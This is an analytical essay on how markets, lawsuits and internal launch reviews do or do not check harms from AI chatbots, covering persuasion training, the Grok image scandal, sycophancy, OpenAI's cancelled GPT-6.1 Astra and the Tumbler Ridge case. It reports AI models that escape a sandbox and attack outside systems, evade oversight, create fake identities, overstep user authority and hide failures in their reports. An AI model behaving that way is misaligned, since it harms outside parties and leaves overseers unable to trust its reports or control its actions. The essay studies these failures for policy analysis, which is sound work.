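Customers' choices can also distort what a model says on a company's behalf. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes for candidates and attract readers on social media. In the sales task, for example, the model wrote two pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personal histories, who chose between the pitches, and training reinforced the winning pitch. In a second method, which usually worked better, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. Another AI model then checked the messages for deception, meaning false product claims in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

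The results for the second method show how much each model improved and how its honesty changed. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
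| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a real bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased as well. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the deceptive share almost tripled from a low level.

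Winning and lying are less closely linked than the paper's title suggests. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen made more false claims in sales but was barely more successful. It may have picked up an exaggerated style from the winning pitches without learning what made them win.

El and Zou checked the simulated customers against real people once, for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. This suggests the simulation is a good guide to which pitch people choose, but it doesn't show that they chose it because of the false claims. The simulation also ended when the customer chose a pitch, so it left out the ways real buyers can punish a seller who disappoints them. Someone who receives a plastic case after reading that it was silicone can return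 it and leave a bad review. This omission matters less for elections and social media, because a reader who believes a false death toll may never find out that it is false.

### Grok and other people's photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly from its own X account. This gave the users what they had asked for but harmed the people in the photographs.

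Interest soared on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. The New York Times conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated just over 3 million. About 23,000 of those showed children, a figure extrapolated from 101 cases in a sample of 20,000.

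By the usual commercial measures, this was a success. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Grok entered the App Store's ten most downloaded apps for the first time that month, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Apptopia that Grok's share of the American market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January.

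The scandal may not have caused that growth. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main reason, and Grok's share had already risen from 1.9% to 14% over the previous year. But any users who left in disgust were too few to show in the totals.

xAI made its changes in stages. On January 8, X limited image generation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. On January 14, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for anyone. Neither change covered Grok's own app and website, and Reuters found in February that the chatbot would still make such images there.

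Governments did much to bring about the second change. AFP's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026) reports that Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations, and that the announcement followed one by California's attorney general. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reports that X blocked the creation of some images only in countries where they were illegal. A company responding to its users' disgust would have had little reason to vary the restrictions by country.

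Apple privately forced a further change. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's reply, which NBC News obtained. Apple said it had rejected an update to Grok as inadequate and had warned xAI that it might remove the app. It approved a later version. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* quotes Apple's judgment that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but the Grok app had not, which fits the gap in xAI's own restrictions.

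The victims' complaints still helped alert the governments, but they did not work directly, whereas complaints about Meta's Instagram feature had led the company to withdraw it within a week. Having an account on the platform cannot explain the difference, because many of Grok's victims were also X users. Meta's feature was new and little used, while Grok's was attracting record traffic and the company's owner was promoting it. Indicator, citing CNN, adds that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image generation at a meeting shortly before the abuse began. If so, the fault was at least partly a mistaken aim, and users can hardly correct such an aim when the person who set it can see that it is popular.

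Formal enforcement has taken much longer than the two weeks between Musk's post and the second restriction. A European Union ban on AI tools for making such nude images did not apply until December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed the new ban or should have enforced the rules it already had.

### Harm that builds up slowly

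The longest of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks. All but a control group talked to a chatbot about personal matters every other day. Users of the flattering version felt more understood after their conversations, and found them more helpful, than users of the neutral version. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They also reported being less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for users of the neutral version.

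The effect is small, and the flattered users did not spend less time with other people. But no individual could have noticed a difference of 0.19 points, let alone traced it to a chatbot they found helpful. Researchers could detect it only by randomly assigning people to chatbots and comparing averages. If the effect is real, a product with hundreds of millions of users could do a great deal of harm this way without anyone complaining about it.

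Some harm is invisible to users because it consists of failing to learn something. In an experiment for *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that fitted it. The chatbot tended to supply examples that confirmed what people already believed. It could do this without saying anything false, so users had no wrong answer to complain about.

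Engagement figures can even improve as the harm grows. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, describes research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions might talk for longer whatever the chatbot said.

### Lawsuits as a late price

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that customers never charged it for. In principle, the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to prevent the harm in the first place. Its expected cost is roughly

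number of people harmed × share who sue and win × average award

and the middle term is usually the weak point. Suppose that a fault will injure 100 people, that each injury represents a loss of $2 million, and that a $50 million safeguard would prevent them all. The safeguard is well worth buying, since the total harm is $200 million. But if only one victim in ten sues and wins, and courts award exactly the loss, the company expects to pay $20 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. The awards would have to be more than two and a half times the loss to change its decision.

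The share of lawsuits over chatbots that succeed could be low because it is hard to prove what caused the harm. A person who harmed themselves after months of conversation with a chatbot may have been ill before the conversations began, and the company holds most of the records. A lawsuit can at least force the company to hand over some of them, which complaints and cancellations cannot do.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, by NPR's count, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies by the start of September 2026 over suicides, mass shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most of these suits were about ChatGPT. On September 2, people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 more.

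Bond mentions no verdict or settlement that made a company change its product. The closest example is OpenAI's statement in April, in response to an earlier group of suits, that it had strengthened its safeguards and improved ChatGPT's responses to signs of distress. The suits may have encouraged that work, but OpenAI also faced public anger and had been working on distress since 2025, so we can't tell how much the suits contributed.

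Lawsuits work much better for some harms than for others. A bereaved family has an obvious claim, but a man who never apologised to his brother because a chatbot took his side has no claim worth bringing. Governments can sometimes act for many people who have each lost a little. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning of its dangers.

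Liability can also lead companies to withhold helpful answers, because they may have to pay for a harmful answer but almost never for withholding a helpful one. If courts award large sums over conversations about suicide, a company's cheapest option may be to have its chatbot give a hotline number and refuse to say more, which could leave some distressed people worse off.

### Can the market price these harms after all?

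Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that a developer also needs money or approval from people other than its individual users. Its reputation affects sales, business customers can run their own tests, insurers can charge more for dangerous products, and rivals can offer something better. Any of these could make a company pay for harm that its users overlook.

Some evidence suggests that flattery can damage a chatbot's reputation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among ChatGPT users and found that some people noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot's judgment. However, only about 1.3% of the discussions reported such a loss of trust, and other users valued the affirmation. In research for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people asked to rate chatbots for flattery very easily distinguished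 the flatterers from the others. This is consistent with the finding that users thought flattering and critical chatbots equally objective, because people can recognise flattery when asked to look for it but may not look when the subject is their own quarrel. Published test scores could help users identify flattering chatbots, and Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits for flattery before release.

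Business customers are probably more demanding when errors cost them money. A shop whose chatbot promises refunds the shop doesn't owe has good reason to test the next model carefully. But a company that sells an AI companion by subscription earns more when its users keep talking, so it has much the same incentive to flatter them as the developer does.

Apple's treatment of Grok is the clearest example of commercial pressure helping people outside the transaction. Apple could cut xAI off from iPhone users, and it had its store's reputation to protect. But senators also pressed Apple to act, warning in a letter published by Senator Wyden's office that inaction would undermine its claims in court that its store was safer than downloading apps directly. It is hard to know whether Apple would have been as firm without their pressure.

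To set a premium, insurers need to know how often a harm occurs, but Mengesha and colleagues' estimate suggests that public records miss almost all harmful conversations. Liability insurance also covers only what the client may have to pay. It can usefully turn the risk of a lawsuit into an annual bill, but if courts award nothing for a harm, the premium for it will be close to zero.

Rivals offer more hope, because people do switch chatbots. ChatGPT's share of the American market fell from 80.9% to 52.9% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia. Nothing links the fall to flattery, though, and Grok was among the chatbots that gained. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, so a more candid product would have plenty of potential customers. But the customers most likely to complain would leave first, as Hirschman argued they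 did on Nigeria's railways, and the flattering product would keep those who like being flattered.

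## Internal launch review and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

If an AI agent does something its user never authorised and leaves it out of its report, the user probably won't complain, because they don't know about it. In September 2026 OpenAI found that a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done, and cancelled the launch. No customer had tried the model, so the correction had to come from *launch review*, the checks and approvals that a model must pass inside the company before release.

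### Who tests, who advises and who decides

The leading developers have each published rules for models that could do very serious harm. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The procedure is similar in all three. Staff test whether a model has certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold the company set in advance, the company must show that its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model.

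The companies' policies differ more in who makes the final decision. The table uses the versions the companies published in 2025. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Staff, with some outside experts | Staff, with some outside experts | Staff, with some outside experts |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders | Internal reviewers and outside experts | Staff who write a "safety case", an argument that the risk is acceptable |
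| Who decides | The chief executive or a deputy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The policy requires notice to the board and to a trust that elects directors, but describes no veto | The framework names nobody |
| What blocks a release | A dangerous capability without sufficient safeguards | A dangerous capability without the required safeguards | An inadequate safety case |

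At OpenAI, the people who know most about a model's faults can only give advice. The chief executive can reject it, and the board can overrule the chief executive.

These thresholds concern what a model can do, while most behaviour errors concern what it tends to do. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also tracked persuasion until OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that this was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from another organisation thought it reasonable to address manipulation through the terms of service, since the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

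A model that gives a false account of its own work is a different problem from one that helps a propagandist. It doesn't fit any of the three remaining categories, and OpenAI tests for it separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. The chapter includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, one of them about coding and another about a broken search tool. OpenAI has published the exact wording of its cyber threshold but has described its alignment standard only in general terms.

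### The slowdown before GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while engineers isolated the training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until late August.

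OpenAI also came to suspect that Astra would be the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

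Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this second test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

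To release a Critical model, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra for attacks and against Astra exceeding its authority unprompted. To reduce misuse by criminals, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the second, OpenAI built tests in which the model had a reason to overstep. One began just after an automatic reviewer had denied the model permission to run a command. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer method. It failed if it retried much the same command or exploited a weak setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. Another test gave the model very hard or impossible hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. GPT-5.6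 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. (In its launch announcement two days later, OpenAI gave the figure for Sol as 48%.)

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations and soon afterwards to paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features. A company can therefore delay a model, restrict access to it or add safeguards instead of simply launching or blocking it, though each of these measures produces false alarms. OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

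Bad results did not always delay a release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called this decline serious but released the model with more monitoring.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, and its own tests supported that. But on September 28 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in the institute's simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might have been more careful with real targets. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment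 red team, pointed out that the model's reasoning about whether it was in a simulation was uncertain, and that it had also attacked targets it described as real.

A model can therefore score 0% on one test of overstepping and still overstep a good deal in other situations. Launch review can find only the faults that its tests detect, and OpenAI had based its test on the incident it had just been through.

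### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation on the same day, September 28. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays the story, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. The new model could do more complex tasks with less human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without assistance.

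Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's account that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI's public wording was milder. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

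Overstepping authority is more dangerous when the model also fails to report it, because the user may not find out. Suppose that a model oversteps its authority in 1% of tasks and fails to report 10% of those cases. Over 10,000 tasks, the user would be unaware of ten unauthorised actions. If both rates doubled, the number would rise to 40. The improvement that OpenAI gave up would have added to the danger, because people who hand over longer tasks and check them less often have fewer chances to notice either fault.

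GPT-6.1 Astra could plausibly have won an A/B test. Users would have seen it finish harder jobs with fewer interruptions, and a report that omits a failure reads better than one that includes it. After overruling its testers in April 2025, OpenAI had promised to block launches over deception even when A/B tests looked good. Cancelling this model is the best public evidence that it has kept that promise. The warning was also easier to act on this time, because Jain could point to two evaluations and a predecessor that had done better on both.

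News of the cancellation came on September 28, the day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI newsletter Transformer, expected this timing to hurt OpenAI commercially and noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson wrote that others would doubtless say OpenAI was dramatising the danger to attract investors, but that there were signs investors disliked all the talk of safety problems.

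OpenAI could have had much more to lose by cancelling the release, though. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before, so it had plenty of new products to show. Blocking a launch would be a harder test of the review if a rival had just moved ahead and OpenAI had nothing else ready.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether the cancellation was a false alarm, because Jain reports a decline on two tests but not how large it was.

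### What became of the two faults

OpenAI cancelled a version of the model but retained most of the work. It said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults that had stopped the release. On October 26 it published a safety report for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the news of the cancellation.

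OpenAI published results on both faults with that release. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the main findings of the safety report in a commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that imitate the work of agents, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which appears to concern this fault. The New Stack reported in a headline that OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen (2026) points out in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* that the headline does not specify the comparison. Doubling a rate of 1% would also mean something very different from doubling a rate of 20%.

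So OpenAI seems to have reduced overstepping to about the level of GPT-6 Astra, but left the misreporting at least partly unfixed. Seven weeks after cancelling a model for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra on two counts, it released one that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on something very similar to one of them.

There is a reasonable case for that decision. Hidden failures do less damage when the model oversteps less often, and the lapse in GPT-6.2 may have been much smaller than the one in GPT-6.1. But OpenAI may also have lowered its standard because it could not delay a new flagship model any longer. GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests would help settle the question. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, since customers who know about the fault can check the model's reports against its work.

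The comparison with GPT-6 Astra did not reassure Mowshowitz, who already considered that model badly aligned. He argued that tests become more misleading as models improve and the problems become harder, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The argument is plausible, but it would make almost any result short of a clear improvement look like a decline.

Users soon noticed some of what the tests had measured. In a second article, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz gathered user reactions, without attempting a representative sample, and described them as mostly negative and "mission creep" as common. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". Users can see mission creep in the finished work, but they may not discover an obstacle that the model never mentioned until much later, if at all. Customers are therefore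 more likely to put pressure on OpenAI over mission creep than over unreported obstacles, which were the fault that still needed repair.

Another fault in GPT-6.2 Astra took far less time to fix. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of the model before launch. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio received access on October 26, reported preliminary findings on October 30 and had updated versions by November 6. The corrected model refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection behind one that already worked. The fix was probably quick because a refusal is a single, well-defined act that testers can check in an afternoon, while honest reporting on hours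 of work is much harder to specify and train.

### Should the company be the one to decide?

Jackson thought that OpenAI had made the right decision and deserved "a fair bit of credit" for it, but objected to the decision being OpenAI's to make.

Jackson argued partly from OpenAI's record, saying that it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and that its agents had attacked outside organisations. When they got into medical data held by the Australian government, the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. Jackson also argued more generally that no private company should decide whether its own product is safe enough, because it has a financial incentive to release the best model on the market rather than hold it back. Even if OpenAI behaved well, Anthropic might take advantage of the delay, and the companies trailing them, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, had huge incentives to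 ignore safety concerns in order to catch up. Jackson wanted regulation that would have governments assess models and decide whether they could be released.

The companies' own rules support the point about competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not add much to the overall risk. Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it found certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios. Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them when they become burdensome.

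A reader commenting on the article argued that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI created it. This is a weak argument about who has the right to decide, since drug companies create their drugs and regulators still decide whether they may sell them. The comment is much stronger as a description of who was in a position to act. In September 2026 OpenAI had the model, the tests and the results, and it could stop the launch before any customer was at risk. Users could not have complained about a model they had never seen, and a citizens' panel would have needed OpenAI to tell it about the problem.

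That reply explains why internal review can be so fast, but it depends on two assumptions that don't fully hold. One is that nobody is exposed to risk from a model until its release. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in testing, and Hugging Face was not a customer for them. A company can also cancel a launch and keep using the model internally, where it may still reach the outside world. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

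The other assumption is that only insiders can have the evidence, but the company controls access to it and can share it with outsiders. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before the public did, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed tests to the safety report on GPT-6 Astra. A government could require such access by law and make the final decision itself.

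A government could not easily replace the work of finding the fault. Jain's team knew which behaviour to test because they had watched earlier models misbehave, and they could compare GPT-6.1 with its predecessor while engineers were still changing the new model. Jackson's proposal is best understood as moving the release decision to a regulator while leaving most of the fault-finding with the developer. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a regulator with a veto would be one more reviewer in series, so fewer harmful models would reach the public, but more of the sound ones would be delayed.

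The case for accepting that delay is strongest where competition is the problem. OpenAI's caution in September put only OpenAI at a disadvantage, and its rivals were free to win over its disappointed users. If every developer had to pass the same test, a company with a poor result would lose less by admitting it, because its competitors could not launch a model with the same fault. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, went further in his comments on the August slowdown. He told Axios that humans would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge, and he wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems altogether.

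A legal veto could also make people inside the company less honest. At present, a safety team that finds a bad result reports it to executives, who can have the model fixed quietly. If the same result could lead a regulator to block the product for months, managers would have more reason to discourage staff from looking for such results or recording them. A regulator that relied on the company's own tests would then see less than the executives see now, so the law would have to ensure independent testing and protect employees who report what they find.

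## Staff warnings that managers overruled or ignored

OpenAI's safety staff could cite two test results when they warned about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company cancelled the launch. Warnings about one user's conversations, or about the company's own rules, are harder to quantify. Managers have sometimes rejected or ignored such warnings, and the public learned of them only because someone raised them outside the company.

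### The path of an escalation

As OpenAI described the process in April 2026, an escalation about a violent user normally begins when classifiers or other automated tools flag a conversation that may break the company's rules. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on. Investigators then assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

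These stages work like Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers in series. Suppose there are four stages and each passes on 80% of the dangerous cases it sees and 20% of the harmless ones. Innocent users are then very well protected, because fewer than two harmless cases in 1,000 will reach the police, but only 41% of the dangerous cases will.

An employee who disagrees with the final decision has few options. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but its account describes no appeal for a reviewer who thinks a manager was wrong to close a case. Managers also get little feedback on these decisions. Most people who write about violence never commit any, so a decision not to call the police nearly always looks right afterwards. As in Prendergast's model of yes-men, an employee who can't show that a warning was correct has little to gain by pressing it.

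### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that an automated system flagged the posts and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

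Police say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an education assistant and herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) gives the number of injured as 27.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. When the police published Van Rootselaar's name, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. The ban had shown her that OpenAI objected to her conversations, but nobody who might have helped or stopped her knew about the ban.

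OpenAI wrote to Canadian ministers on February 26, two days after they questioned its representatives. It promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said that its referral rule had become more flexible, and that it would report the June account if it found the account now.

According to the letter, that revision began "several months ago", so OpenAI was already rethinking the rule before the shooting. This did not help Tumbler Ridge, because the police learned of the June account only after people had died. A better rule applies to old cases only if somebody reopens them, which Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to do. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that, according to Solomon, Altman said the work had begun.

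Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated April 23, saying he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The letter did not mention that employees had wanted to do so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

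### Who made the decision?

OpenAI accepts that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account and considered telling the police. It disputes much of what the victims' lawsuits allege about how it reached its decision. The table draws on Bond's report of the lawsuits and the reply from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
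| What did the review find? | No credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| Who decided? | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, took no part, and the investigators do not report to him | Lehane or someone under him overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision |
| Did public relations matter? | No | Yes, the company put its image first |

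The plaintiffs make the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. Kwon categorically denies it. He said that the investigators and the legal department, who report to him, define and apply the standards for referrals, but he did not name the person who decided this case. The Wall Street Journal's sources support the claim that some employees urged a referral and leaders refused, which is narrower than what the lawsuits allege.

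The remedy depends on who made the decision in June 2025. If investigators and lawyers applied a written threshold in good faith, the threshold was the error, and OpenAI has changed it. If a department concerned with the company's image overruled the specialists, a more flexible rule may achieve little, because the same department could overrule the next referral. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people who look at the safety systems are those who make money from them, a problem that exists whoever made the decision.

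Internal messages would probably settle the matter, if the lawsuits go far enough to bring them out. In September 2026 OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the federal court in California to dismiss the cases, arguing that courts in British Columbia were better placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Eby had blamed OpenAI for the latest suits, saying it had abandoned mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). Later that month the province sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

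### The cost of a lower threshold

OpenAI had respectable reasons for a strict rule. People write about violence when they are angry, working on a novel, or trying to understand the news. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Frequent reports could also discourage people from confiding violent thoughts, which would give both ChatGPT and the police fewer chances to intervene.

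Attackers are so rare that even careful reviewers will report many more harmless people than dangerous ones. In the following example, only the number of users is real. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put it at more than 900 million a week. Suppose that software sends one user in 10,000, or 90,000 people, to human review over a year, and that 90 of them are planning an attack. Under a strict threshold, staff report 40% of the planners and 0.5% of the others. A lower threshold raises those shares to 80% and 5%.

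| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 36 | 72 |
| Harmless users reported | about 450 | about 4,500 |
| Share of reports that are false alarms | 93% | 98% |

With the lower threshold, 36 more planners are identified and about 4,050 more harmless people are reported, or roughly 112 for each extra planner. Many people would accept that to prevent a massacre if a report leads to a tactful conversation with a police officer, but they might not if it often leads to an armed raid or time in jail.

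But this calculation treats all harmless users alike, and the June account was unusual because about a dozen employees had discussed it and some of them wanted to call the police. OpenAI has not said how often employees want to call the police about an account. If it happens 20 times a year, reporting every such case would produce at most 20 false alarms, and the strict rule would be very hard to defend. The leaders' caution looks much more reasonable if it happens 5,000 times a year.

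The police also had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Although the police already knew about her, a report would probably have added useful information, because a threat means more when the person who makes it has had access to guns. In the illustrative example, one reviewed user in 1,000 is a planner. If the police hold a record that is 50 times as common among planners as among other users, the chance that a reviewed user with that record is a planner rises to nearly 5%. Neither the company nor the police could make that inference alone. But nobody can know whether the police would have acted on a report, or whether acting would have prevented the shooting.

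OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. To support its statement that referrals were disrupting violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody, accused of discussing plans to kill his young son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

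Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post, describes a Florida case with a clearer outcome. A former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, detectives matched the chats with texts he had sent her, and he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. But he had named a victim, a method and a date, so the case is weak evidence on whether a lower reporting threshold finds dangerous people who are vaguer.

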